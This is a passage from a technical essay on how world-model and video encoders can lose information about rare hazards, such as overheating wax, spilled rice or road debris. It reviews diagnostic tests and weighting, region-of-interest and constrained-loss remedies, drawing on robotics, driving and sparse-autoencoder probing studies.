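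The information score is also an average, so it can hide the loss of a rare hazard among more common ones. If 19 of the 20 hazards are stopped vehicles and one is an exhaust pipe, an encoder that keeps every vehicle and drops the pipe scores 0.92, higher than any score in the wax task. To detect such a loss, testers would have to compute the score separately for each kind of hazard, which requires enough labelled examples of each.

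Kim and colleagues' other diagnostic shows how easily a score can mislead when failures are rare. They gave each world model three steps of history, had it predict the next 16 steps without further images, and checked whether it classified the outcomes correctly. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of "safe" predictions that are correct with the share of safe outcomes that the model labels "safe". In the wax task, the colour-only model scored 0.899 and the model with both cameras scored 0.986. But about 90% of the outcomes were safe, so always predicting "safe" would have scored about 0.947.

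In the rice task, the two models' F1 scores were almost equal, 0.988 and 0.991. But when their predictions disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time and the colour-only model about 25%.

### Two remedies and their costs

An extra sensor can help during training even if the finished robot doesn't carry it. For the wax task, Kim and colleagues trained a third world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. With the filter built on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

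This filter timed the lift far less precisely than the one that also had an infrared camera. On the scale of the infrared image, where 0.75 marks overheating, it took over at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The filter with both cameras took over at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The trials did little to test this timing, because lifting the pan was always the right response in the end. A filter that always lifted the pan immediately would also have succeeded in every trial, even though it would never have heated the wax. The 20 successes in 20 trials are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%, the lower end of the 95% interval that Kim and colleagues report.

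The encoder in this third model scored only 0.15 on the information test, slightly below the ordinary colour encoder. Reconstructing infrared images in training cannot add temperature information to a colour image. It may instead have taught the model how lifting the pan affects the wax, though Kim and colleagues could not separate the effect of better latent states from that of better predictions. The encoder's low score did not mean that the controller would fail, because a robot can be safe without temperature information if its model has learned that lifting the pan always helps.

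For the rice task, Kim and colleagues left the models unchanged and adjusted the failure probability at which the robot stops pouring. For each of 50 recorded spills, they noted the highest failure probability the model had predicted for the actions that caused it. They then set the limit so that only about 12% of spills would fall below it. The limit was 24% for the model with touch and 2% for the colour-only model, because the colour-only model had rated so many real spills as unlikely. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees the chosen rate on average if new runs resemble the recorded ones.

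With a full bottle, both robots then spilled in 14% of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the robot with touch completed the motion in 60% of trials and the colour-only robot in 18%. The colour-only robot treated full and empty bottles almost alike and avoided most spills by rarely pouring from either. Calibration can make a system more cautious when it can't distinguish safe cases from hazardous ones, but it can't add the information needed to tell them apart.

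### What the camera hid and what the encoder dropped

The wax and rice study does not separate two possible causes of missing information. A colour camera may not capture how hot the wax is, and the encoder may drop any signs of heat the camera does capture. Wang and colleagues use the term "state aliasing" for any case in which an internal state fails to distinguish different physical situations, whether because the observation was insufficient, compression removed a critical feature, or the model failed to combine observations over time. They recommend leaving the cause unresolved when a study cannot identify it.

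In this study, the camera is the more likely cause, since rice isn't visible through an opaque bottle. In the wax task, Kim and colleagues used the safety classifier's error to adjust the whole world model, including the encoder, so training directly rewarded the encoder for keeping any visible sign of overheating. The score was still only 0.221. The experiments are good evidence that a latent planner is unsafe when its latent state omits the hazard, but weak evidence that the distortion measure caused the omission.

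To separate the causes, researchers could train a strong classifier directly on the colour images, without compression, as a control and compute its information score on the same test frames. The gap between 1 and the classifier's score estimates the information missing from the images, and the gap between the classifier's score and the probe's score estimates the information the encoder lost. If the classifier scored 0.25 on the wax images, the encoder would have lost almost nothing. If it scored 0.70, the encoder would have lost about two thirds of the available information. Both scores are lower bounds, so the comparison is fair only if the probe is as powerful as the classifier. Both should also receive the same stretch of video, since the time a pan has spent on the hotplate is a clue to its temperature.

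The published numbers already allow one such comparison. Kim and colleagues labelled a frame unsafe when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75. The infrared image therefore fully determines the label, and a perfect classifier using it would score 1. The probe on the infrared encoder's output scored 0.801, and the camera cannot be the cause of the shortfall. The encoder may have dropped the information, a linear probe may have been too simple to extract it, or the 32 training recordings may have been too few.

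A stronger experiment on distortion measures would keep the camera and the recordings fixed and train several encoders of equal size, each with a different loss. Any difference in their scores for the same hazard would then come from the losses.

### Pairs of scenes with the same latent state

To rule out the camera as the reason a hazard is missing, testers can photograph a lane with and without an exhaust pipe and check that the two images differ. They then run both images through the encoder. If the two latent states are identical, the encoder has dropped the pipe, at least in that scene. The test doesn't use a probe, so a better probe couldn't change the result.

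Usually the latent states will differ a little, because no two photographs are the same. A useful comparison is

r = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₀)‖ / ‖φ(x₀′) − φ(x₀)‖

where φ is the encoder, x₁ shows the lane with the pipe, x₀ shows it without, and x₀′ is a second photograph of the empty lane taken a moment later. A ratio near 1 means that the pipe changes the latent state no more than ordinary camera noise does. This is a warning sign but not proof of loss, since the pipe might always shift the latent state in the same direction, which a planner could learn to recognise. Testers would need many pairs to find out. For encoders that add randomness to the code, such as Dreamer's, they would also have to encode each photograph several times.

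The next step is to run the planner on both latent states. If it chooses the same action when the safe actions differ, the omission matters for that planner. If the action stays the same even though the latent states differ clearly, the encoder has kept the pipe and the fault is in a later component.

Paired scenes cover only the hazards that someone thought to photograph. Wang and colleagues describe a test that needs no list of hazards. It compares two estimates of future reward that depend on the history of observations in different ways. If the latent state contained everything relevant, the estimates should agree, so a disagreement shows that something is missing. However, the test would not reveal the loss of a hazard that has no effect on the reward.

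### Comparing the input and output of an encoder

In many vision-language models, an image encoder produces a detailed description of the image, and a second network, the connector, converts it into a form that the language model can use. This makes it possible to compare the description directly before and after conversion. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the connectors of three models by finding the images most similar to each image according to the description before the connector, then repeating the search with the description after it. About half of the most similar images changed in two of the models, and nearly 90% changed in the third, Qwen2.5-VL.

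Such a change is not always a loss. Li and colleagues also searched for photographs of the same bird species. For the first two models, the share of searches with a correct photograph among the top five fell after the connector, for instance from 22% to 17% for LLaVA. For Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 12% to 26% because the connector had rearranged the images in a way that made birds easier to recognise. The connector cannot add information about the image, so the rise shows that the measure reflected how easily a simple search could use the information as well as how much there was.

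Li and colleagues also trained networks to reconstruct the original description of each image patch from the connector's output. Large errors show which patches lost detail. In one photograph, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a row, and several patches containing the answer had some of the largest errors. More generally, large losses in the part of an image relevant to a question predicted that the models would have difficulty answering it. This method locates losses without anyone having to name a hazard first. But the reconstruction error is again a squared error, so it can be small even when the lost detail is important.

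### Sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

Language models provide the clearest case of an encoder losing some of the information about a hazard. The encoder is a sparse autoencoder, trained to minimize squared error plus a penalty for using many features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the autoencoder's description of a language model's activity keeps the information that a user's request is harmful.

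They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, using about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. They then tested the probes on similar prompts and on unfamiliar ones with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests that looked harmful. They measured the probability that a probe rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On the model's original activity, this probability was over 99.9% even for unfamiliar prompts, so that activity contained the information needed to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

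When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead, its score fell by 0.2 percentage points on familiar kinds of prompt and by 4.8 points on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, the share of pairs ranked wrongly rose from at most one in a thousand to about one in twenty. Training the autoencoder further on conversations reduced the drop to 3.9 points. A test on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the reconstruction was nearly as good as the original.

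Smith and colleagues also hoped that a probe using only a few of the autoencoder's features would work better on unfamiliar prompts, but it did worse than an ordinary probe. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, that the autoencoder may have learned the right concepts badly or not at all, or that its features may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones.

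In a reply, the researcher Sam Marks disputed what this second result shows, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not make probes with few features generalise better. One of the study's researchers answered that a large gap is still a bad sign, because people need to detect harmful intent. Marks's objection is a good one, but it does not apply to the probe on the full reconstruction, which could use everything the autoencoder kept. That probe may have done worse on unfamiliar prompts because it learned a less general rule, even though the information survived. Training a new probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would show whether it did.

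Probes can find the same information in more than one place. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that a linear probe could detect harmful intent in 12 language models with 100 labelled examples of each class. But two ways of reading the models' activity gave nearly perpendicular directions, and removing one left the other essentially intact. The hazard may therefore still be present after an encoder erases the direction that one probe relied on.

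Researchers usually judge autoencoders by their reconstruction error. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is justified. They trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some of them thousands of times as common as others. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most common ones.

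Frequency was not the only cause. When all the features were equally common, one type of autoencoder still recovered just 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. A feature counts as recovered when a single learned feature closely matches it, so an autoencoder could fail to recover a feature and still keep some information about it, mixed with other information. Even so, the reconstruction error did not show which features a user could find.

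Korznikov and colleagues then fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and tested them on real language models. In a test of how well single features match known concepts, these autoencoders scored 0.69, and fully trained ones scored 0.72. A hazard test needs a similar comparison. If a probe does equally well on an untrained encoder, its success is not evidence that training taught the encoder to keep the hazard.

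*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on 113 classification tasks, including versions in which only 5% of examples belonged to one class. Adding sparse autoencoders to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, by two of the same researchers, suggests that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the tasks people care about.

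### Prediction errors during operation

All these tests need labelled hazards or paired scenes, which a robot at work doesn't have. It can, however, compare what its world model predicted with what happened. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter on this comparison. At each step the model predicts the next latent state ẑₜ, the encoder then infers a latent state zₜ from that prediction and the new camera image, and the error is

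eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖

The filter uses recent prediction errors to set a radius around its next prediction, searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest safety rating, and takes over if that rating is too low. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter seldom interferes.

Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius, aiming for a fixed share of errors, here 20%, to fall outside it. The allowed share starts at 0.20. Each error outside the radius lowers the allowed share by 0.04, which tends to widen the next radius, and each error inside raises it by 0.01. These adjustments balance when one error in five falls outside. A calibrated maximum limits how far the search can move from the prediction.

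In a simulation, Cao and Bansal added a slippery patch where a car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose sharply when the car entered the patch, and their filter steered it away from an obstacle. With earlier filters, the car hit the obstacle. One of those filters relied on disagreement among several predictors, but all of them had learned the same wrong speed, so their predictions matched.

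A real robot arm then had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In replays of failed throws with outdated camera images, the new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best earlier filter. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others. In simulated tasks, its early interventions also left more attempts unfinished. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts to errors after they appear and does not formally guarantee safety.

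The method cannot detect a hazard that the encoder never represents. If two drives differ only by an exhaust pipe in the lane, and the encoder gives the same latent states zₜ in both, then the predictions ẑₜ that start from those states are also the same, and so are the errors. The filter therefore does the same thing in both drives until the car hits the pipe and the jolt changes something that the latent state does contain. Searching for the worst latent state nearby is unlikely to help, because the safety rating never had a latent state that represents a pipe to learn from.

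The slippery patch was different because it changed the car's motion while there was still time to steer, and the latent state evidently contained that motion. So prediction error can reveal a hidden cause through its early effects. Overheating wax has few early effects that a colour camera can show, and debris has none before the collision unless other cars react to it.

Models trained to predict their own codes have the same weakness during training, because the predictor adjusts to whatever the encoder produces (*Predictive Closure*, 2026).

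A check for omitted hazards needs a reference outside the encoder, such as the original image. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) examined both latent error and image error in a system that looks for unusual handwritten digits. The encoder can give an unusual digit a latent state that resembles a normal one, so the latent error is small even though the reconstructed image is clearly wrong. Comparing the reconstructed image with the original would expose that digit, but probably not the exhaust pipe, which adds very little to the squared error. A radar with its own connection to the planner would be a better reference, because any object it detects in a lane that the latent state shows as empty is a discrepancy, whatever the encoder dropped.

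## Giving hazard-relevant detail more weight

If a test shows that an encoder drops a hazard its camera can see, the designers can change the distortion measure. The most direct change is a hazard weight, a factor that raises the penalty for errors on hazard-relevant detail:

d(x, x̂) = ‖W(x)(x̂ − x)‖²

The matrix W(x) scales the error before it is squared. In the simplest version, it multiplies every error by 1 in ordinary frames and by a in hazardous ones. With a = 10, an error in a hazardous frame is penalised 100 times as heavily as the same error in an ordinary frame. Because W depends on the original frame, a person or a program has to identify which training frames are hazardous.

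### The price of a weight in bits

Linder and Zamir (1999), in *High-Resolution Source Coding for Non-Difference Distortion Measures*, worked out how many bits such a weight takes when the permitted error is small. For an input with n components and a limit D on the average weighted error, the rate approaches

R(D) ≈ h(X) − (n/2) log₂(2πeD/n) + E log₂ |det W(X)|

Here h(X) is the differential entropy, which measures how spread out the source's values are. The determinant det W(x) is the factor by which W(x) stretches volumes. Without weighting, the determinant is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the last term is the rate added by the weights.

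The Gaussian formula from reverse water-filling explains this term. To meet the same limit on weighted error, the encoder must make errors in hazardous frames a times smaller than elsewhere. This takes ½ log₂(a²) = log₂ a more bits per component in those frames. If a share p of the frames is hazardous, the average increase is p log₂ a bits per component. With 1% hazardous frames and a = 10, the increase is 0.01 × 3.32, or about 0.033 bits per component.

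If the rate cannot rise, the error in ordinary frames must increase. Allowing k times as much squared error saves ½ log₂ k bits per component, and setting this saving equal to p log₂ a gives k = a^(2p). In the example, squared error rises by 4.7% in ordinary frames and falls to about a hundredth of its former level in hazardous frames.

| Share of hazardous frames | Factor a | Average extra bits per component | Rise in ordinary squared error at a fixed rate |
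|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0033 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.033 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.066 | 9.6% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.33 | 58% |

Weighting hazard-relevant detail therefore takes few extra bits when hazards are rare and the labels cover little else, but many more when designers label a tenth of all frames as hazardous as a precaution.

The formula holds only when errors are small and every component already gets bits. In the ten-component example, where the hazard starts below the water level, giving it a weight of 20 takes 1.6 extra bits at the same limit on total error, while the formula gives 2.2.

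Linder and Zamir also require the input to have a continuous distribution with finite differential entropy and finite average squared size. The weights may jump at boundaries but must otherwise vary smoothly. The average of the inverse squared weights must be finite, which rules out giving the background a weight of zero.

The extra bit rate is also an average over frames. The encoder uses 3.3 extra bits per component in one frame in a hundred and none in the others, so a code with the same length for every frame would usually do worse. At high fidelity, the decoder can identify hazardous frames from the reconstruction and needs no separate label. It might need one at low fidelity, which would add about 0.08 bits per frame when 1% of frames are hazardous.

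For a single component, Linder and Zamir describe a practical scheme called companding. The encoder stretches the scale so that hazardous values lie ten times further apart, rounds to an evenly spaced grid, and gives common values shorter codes. The decoder reverses the stretching. The scheme uses about a quarter of a bit more than the theoretical limit.

### Infinite penalties

In the 1% example, each further tenfold increase in *a* adds 0.033 bits per component, so an infinite weight on a continuous quantity would take infinitely many bits. An infinite penalty on errors in a yes-or-no hazard flag takes only a finite number. *Rate-distortion Theory with Non-finite Distortion Measures* shows that, for codes that turn each long block of symbols into a fixed number of bits, the number needed depends on whether the limit applies to the average penalty or only has to hold with high probability.

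Suppose every wrong flag has an infinite penalty and the hazard appears in one frame in a thousand. If the limit only has to hold with high probability, the code may fail on a few very unusual blocks. This near-lossless coding takes 0.011 bits per frame, the entropy of the flag. If the limit applies to the average, a single wrong flag in any possible block, however unlikely, makes the average infinite. The code must then reproduce every block exactly, which takes one bit per frame. A variable-length code could avoid most of the extra bits by using long descriptions only for unusual blocks.

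More generally, the rate under an average limit is the larger of the usual rate for an average penalty of D and the rate needed to keep the penalty finite for every possible block.

The required bit rate falls if only misses have an infinite penalty. Answering "hazard" then never incurs an infinite penalty, so the encoder can reserve one message that makes the decoder answer "hazard" for an entire block. If false alarms have a penalty of 1 and the average penalty may be at most 0.01, ruling out every miss takes about 0.0066 bits per frame, fewer than sending the exact flag would take. For a car, however, the reserved message would mean treating every frame in the block as hazardous, which would last 33 seconds with blocks of 1,000 frames.

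### Weighted losses in video world models

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) applies input-dependent weights to a model that predicts 25 frames of driving video. The model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a large video generator, and predicts future frames in the code of a pretrained variational autoencoder. The second stage of training uses the loss

L = E[ λ(s) Σ W (ẑ − z)² ], with W = 1 + q Ā

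The sum runs over all the numbers in the video clip's code, where z is the true code and ẑ is the predicted one. The factor λ(s) depends on how much noise the training procedure has added. Ā is large where there are boxes around other road users, and q is 1 when the boxes are available and 0 otherwise. The method therefore needs a box around every road user in the training videos. The boxes in the accident videos cover people, vehicles and bicycles, so an exhaust pipe in the lane would get no extra weight.

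The extra weight is modest. The researchers scale Ā so that its squared values add up to 1 in each channel of a clip. If a pedestrian fills 16 of the 2,560 positions in each of the 25 frames and Ā is spread evenly over those positions, each one gets an extra weight of 1/√400, or 5%. For a car that fills 16 times as many positions, each one gets about 1.25%.

The researchers also changed the training data. They mixed routine driving with real accident videos, and after balancing, 41% of the training samples showed crashes. They compared their model with two earlier ones, Vista and GEM, on 100 recordings that ended in a collision. Each model received one frame and the car's own path, and predicted what the other road users would do. People who did not know which model had produced a video judged whether it showed a collision.

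The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials. At ten moments in each trial, a world model had to support a choice between braking and continuing. They counted the choice as correct if it matched what the safety driver did.

| Test | Vista | GEM | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted a real collision 0.5 seconds ahead | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Predicted a collision in safe clips from the accident collection | 2% | 2% | 8% |
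| Correctly kept driving before the dummy crossed | 100% | Not tested | 90% |
| Correctly braked once the dummy was crossing | 30% | Not tested | 100% |

The new model was safer but slightly more cautious, and all three of its mistakes with the dummy were braking too early. On 200 difficult scenes from the driving benchmark NAVSIM, where exactly one of two candidate paths succeeded, using the new model to choose the path gave a driving score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always choosing the better path. This score covers progress and comfort as well as safety, so the gain in safety did not reduce overall driving performance. However, the model takes 23 seconds to generate one video, which is far too slow for a moving car.

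The accident videos may account for most of these gains. The researchers trained a version without the box weights, but used it only to test how closely generated road users followed specified paths. The weights improved path-following, especially for pedestrians. The effect of the weights on predicting collisions or choosing actions remains unknown.

*Beyond the Happy Path*, a study of robot world models, uses a stronger form of weighting. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) adds a term for the regions where a robot touches objects:

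L_region = Σ M (ẑ − z)² / Σ M

The mask M covers objects and their surroundings and is calculated from the objects' positions and shapes and the camera's viewpoint. Dividing by the total mask makes the term an average over the region, so a small region counts as much as a large one. In an ordinary average over 4,096 pixels, the four-pixel exhaust pipe has about 0.1% of the weight. If the mask were drawn tightly around the pipe, the pipe would have all the weight in this term. The researchers report results for five large pretrained video models.

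The shape of the mask can matter more than finely graded weights. *EVEWorld* (2026), which presents a world model for robot manipulation, compared five levels of weight, from 0.5 to 6, with a single weight of 3 over a broad region. Average performance was similar, so it used the single weight for simplicity. A narrower mask with the same weight was more sensitive to gaps in its coverage, because errors also occurred near the gripper and along the arm's path.

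*CAER* (2026) takes its weights from the effects of actions rather than from a list of objects. Its maps emphasize the robot's hand, the objects it handles and the points of contact more than plain squared error does. Such a rule might give little weight to an obstacle that the arm has not yet approached.

In all this work, the weights apply to the predictor's errors. The driving researchers froze the variational autoencoder, so their weights could not change what it keeps, and the added term in *Beyond the Happy Path* also takes its targets from codes. If the encoder has dropped a pipe from those codes, the predictor cannot learn about it, however large the weight. Weighting the loss of V-JEPA 2 would not help either, because if both codes omit the pipe, the error for the pipe is zero at any weight.

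No one seems to have published a test in which they retrained a large video model's encoder with hazard weights and then measured which hazards its codes kept. The test would need at least one target from outside the network, such as the image itself or a hazard label.

### Region-of-interest coding

Image and video codecs have long used a form of weighting called region-of-interest coding, which gives more bits to selected parts of a picture. A video codec rounds its coefficients to multiples of a step size. In HEVC, also known as H.265, lowering the quantisation parameter by 6 halves the step. This cuts the squared error to about a quarter, as a weight of 4 would, and takes roughly one more bit per coefficient at high rates. To achieve a = 10, an engineer would lower the parameter by about 20. The codec needs a map of the important regions before it compresses the frame.

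*Foveated Compression for Immersive Telepresence Visualization* (2025) supplies HEVC with such a map for people who control robots remotely. It compresses the edges of the operator's view more heavily, because human vision resolves less detail there. The weighting does not account for danger, so a person approaching from the side would first appear in the coarsest part of the picture.

A program can also predict where viewers will look. According to *How Much Does Saliency Accuracy Matter for Saliency-Guided 360-degree Image Compression?* (2026), no such predictor for 360-degree video is at once accurate, fast enough for remote control and well suited to compression.

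*Region-Adaptive Generative Compression with Spatially Varying Diffusion Models* (2026) explains that block-based weighting in older codecs such as JPEG2000 often left visible seams between regions, and that many learned codecs produced poor backgrounds. Its own codec generates realistic content both inside and outside the chosen regions, which could be a disadvantage for safety because it risks miscompressions in the background.

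The JPEG AI standard has a region-of-interest feature that controls how many bits each part of an image gets. Hofer and Böhme suggest testing whether it can prevent miscompressions, but note that this requires knowing or predicting where they will occur. They also suggest testing a codec by Zhou and colleagues that finds text in screen images and gives those regions more weight in the training loss. Photographs differ greatly from screen images, so the codec may not preserve text on road signs as well as it does text on a screen. JPEG AI can also decode selected regions without processing the whole image, as *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (2026) describes, but that does not give those regions more detail.

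In *SEG-JPEG*, Donnelly, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a small delivery vehicle that an operator can drive remotely over 4G. A detection program finds people, bicycles and vehicles in each frame and paints each group a different shade of grey. The system then compresses the frame heavily in greyscale, and the operator's screen turns the three shades into red, green and blue.

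This halved the data rate from 1,000 to 500 kilobits per second. The median delay between the camera and the screen was 198 milliseconds, at 10 frames a second. Remote control becomes difficult when the total delay exceeds about 300 milliseconds. The conventional codec H.264 had a similar delay at the same data rate and delivered 30 frames a second, but its picture became too distorted to use when the vehicle moved.

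Donnelly and colleagues judged clarity by looking at the images. A gain in safety is plausible, but they did not measure whether operators noticed more pedestrians or drove more safely. The highlights depend on the detector, so a pedestrian it misses, or an object outside its three groups, such as an exhaust pipe, remains part of the coarse grey background. Greyscale also removes the colour of traffic lights and brake lights.

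### Training the latent state to predict safety costs

Weights on pixels or regions require designers to say where a hazard is. Another method only requires them to say when something harmful happened. The world model gets an additional prediction target, a safety cost cₜ that might equal 1 when the robot hits something and 0 otherwise:

L = L_world − λ_c ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here L_world is the usual loss, hₜ and zₜ are the memory and code, as in DreamerV3, and λ_c sets the weight of the new term. Training now favors a latent state that keeps whatever helps predict the cost, wherever it is in the image. The recordings must contain enough harmful events to learn from.

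*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2023) used a latent model that predicts both rewards and safety violations. *SafeDreamer* (2023) added safety costs to the Dreamer family of world models and reported almost no violations. Later systems extend this approach. *VLM-SAFE* (2025), which uses DreamerV3 for driving, adds one predictor for cost and another for the probability that a state is safe. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a safe policy for robots that rely on vision, and *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the model extra information during training.

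The weight λ_c may have to be large. If harm occurs in one frame in a thousand, even perfect prediction lowers the cost term by only about 0.008 per frame. In the earlier example, an invisible error in the shade of the road added 0.41 to the squared pixel error. λ_c would have to be roughly 50 for losing all information about the harm to count as much as that error.

The timing of the label also matters, as it did for the spilled rice. A cost that appears only on impact does little to train the encoder to represent the pipe several seconds earlier. SafeDreamer also trains a critic to estimate future costs, but its published algorithm updates the critic and the world model in separate steps, which suggests that the critic does not directly train the encoder.

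Results for these systems measure behaviour, so they do not show how much of any gain came from a better latent state. In their survey, Wang and colleagues list SafeDreamer as a defence at the planning stage and RePo as one that protects the internal state.

Safer behaviour can also reduce task performance. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared SafeDreamer with other methods on simulated robots. SafeDreamer had very few violations but earned much less reward, and it failed to learn two of the harder tasks. In one, it could not collect data because it needed episodes of more than 16 steps and the task sometimes ended sooner.

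### A separate limit on hazard error

In a weighted sum, a large improvement elsewhere can make up for a worse result on the hazard. *SafeDrive* (2026), for example, trains a driving system on a sum of six terms, several of them about safety, each with its own coefficient. Designers can instead give the hazard its own limit:

minimise I(X; X̂) subject to E d_task ≤ D_task and E[ d_hazard | hazard present ] ≤ D_hazard

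The second average should cover only the inputs that contain the hazard. If it covered all inputs, a hazard that appears in one frame in a thousand could have a thousand times the intended error and still meet the limit. Designers need labels for the hazard and a limit on the error they can accept on it, but they do not have to compare that error with errors elsewhere.

During training, a multiplier η can enforce the limit:

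L = R + λ d_task + η d_hazard

η ← max(0, η + α(d_hazard − D_hazard))

The multiplier rises while the hazard error is above the limit and falls while it is below, and α sets the speed of adjustment. In the ten-component example, a limit of 0.003 would have nearly the same effect as a weight of 20, without anyone having to find out that a weight of 5 has no effect.

The nearest published test limits the harm caused by a robot's behaviour rather than the error of its encoder. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns images and written instructions into movements. The robot practises inside a world model built on Wan 2.2, a large video generator. One network estimates from the predicted frames whether the robot is succeeding. Another estimates from the current latent state and the planned movements how likely the robot is to touch an obstacle. A multiplier like η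 raises the penalty for risky movements whenever the average predicted risk is above 0.2.

The researchers trained the world model and both estimators on 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. They then compared methods that all started from the same fine-tuned model. The table shows results for the simulated tasks with obstacles near the target object. The last column is derived from the two before it.

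| Method | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision | Share of completed tasks with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1% | 39.0% | 25% |
| WMPO (world model, no safety limit) | 60.6% | 44.9% | 26% |
| SafeVLA (safety limit, no world model) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 17% |
| SafeDojo (both) | 64.5% | 53.3% | 17% |

SafeDojo did better than SafeVLA because it completed more tasks, not because it had fewer collisions. When the researchers moved the obstacles further away but kept them in the robot's path, the two methods safely completed almost the same share of tasks (49.6% and 49.5%). On five real tasks, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts and completed 70% without a collision. These were the best results of any method, though the number of trials was modest.

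In tests on a single simulated task, removing the collision estimator reduced safe completions from 48% to 38%. Replacing the adjustable multiplier with a fixed one raised total completions from 60% to 68% but lowered safe completions from 48% to 46%.

The multiplier's starting value still strongly affected the results. The robot completed 38% of attempts safely with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, and 26% with 0.6. Overall completion rates followed the same pattern, at 46%, 74%, and 36%. Training lasted at most 100 updates, which may have been too few to correct a poor starting value. A separate limit therefore reduces the need to tune a weight but does not remove it.

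Meeting the limit on predicted risk also does not guarantee safety in practice. The selected version of SafeDojo had an average predicted risk of 0.10, half the permitted level, but the researchers caution that this does not show that the robot meets its safety limit in use.

A very strict limit can even make safety worse. In the comparison that included SafeDreamer, a standard method with a total cost limit of 2 per episode had the worst results for both reward and safety. The same method did much better with a limit of 25.

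SafeDojo appears to have trained its collision estimator separately from the world model, so the estimator works much like a probe, and its errors would not have changed what the latent state keeps. The estimator assigned a higher risk to a random harmful step than to a random harmless one 91% to 97% of the time, so the latent state already contained a good deal of information about the obstacles in these scenes. No published work seems to have set a separate limit on the hazard error of a large video encoder.

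### Penalties based on consequences or rarity

A measure can also take its penalties from what an error leads to, as regret does for decisions. Walsh (2026), in *Support Sufficiency as Consequence-Sensitive Compression in Belief Arbitration*, considers a system that has to choose between hypotheses and can carry forward only a summary of the evidence. The summary is good enough if

E[ U(π*) − U(π_ρ) ] ≤ ε

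where U is the usefulness of a policy, π* is the policy the system would choose with all the evidence, and π_ρ is the one it chooses from a summary with level of detail ρ. Designers need to know how useful each policy is, and which one would be best with full information. ε should be small when slightly different evidence calls for very different actions.

In a small simulation, Walsh found that systems that adjusted their level of detail to the stakes did better than any with a fixed level. The system with a fixed high level chose the right hypothesis most often but had lower total usefulness, because detail counted against usefulness and splitting experience into many narrow cases slowed its learning. However, the criterion is an average, so it can still permit a very large loss in a very rare case.

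Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, use an existing controller C to measure consequences. Their world model generates the camera image Î that should appear in a given physical state, and its loss is

L = mean[ w (Î − I)² ] + λ ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²

The second term compares the controller's action on the generated image with its action on the real image I. The weights w in the first term also come from the controller. Geng and colleagues cover one small patch of the real image at a time, measure how much the action changes, and give the most influential pixels the highest weight. They keep λ between 0.1 and 1 because larger values made the images worse without further reducing the error in the actions.

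They used the model to calculate guaranteed limits on the behaviour of a simulated braking system and three simpler control tasks. The ranges for the safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from an earlier type of image generator. Unlike the earlier type, their model also has no random input, so the loss may not be the main reason for the improvement. As with Policy-Shaped Prediction, a hazard that the controller ignores gets no extra weight.

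Other measures use rarity as a sign of importance. She, Liu and Fan (2019), in *Information Measure Similarity Theory*, define the message importance of a source as

L(ϖ, X) = Σ p(xᵢ) e^{ϖ(1 − p(xᵢ))}

Each event's weight is proportional to its probability p(xᵢ) times a factor that grows as the event becomes rarer, at a rate controlled by ϖ. The method needs only these probabilities, not hazard labels.

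She and colleagues mainly study values of ϖ up to 2 divided by the largest probability. For a hazard in one frame in a thousand, this allows a ϖ of about 2. The factor for a hazardous frame is then 7.4, but the hazard still has less than 1% of the total importance. ϖ would have to be about 6.9 for the hazard to account for half of the total. Rare events dominate the measure at such values, which She and colleagues consider suitable for detecting anomalies.

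A measure of this kind gives equally rare objects the same weight, whether or not they are dangerous. An exhaust pipe in the lane gets the same weight as a hot-air balloon above the road if both are equally uncommon.

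## Choosing the weights when hazards are rare, disputed or unknown

Hazard weights can be wrong, just as squared error can. Testing a system only on cases where a hazard occurred is a poor way to check them, because it rewards systems that exaggerate the hazard.

### Scoring only the disasters

Suppose a road is icy on 10% of winter mornings, and no one can tell the night before which mornings those will be. One forecaster always gives a 10% chance of ice, and another always gives 90%. The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where ice counts as 1 and no ice as 0.

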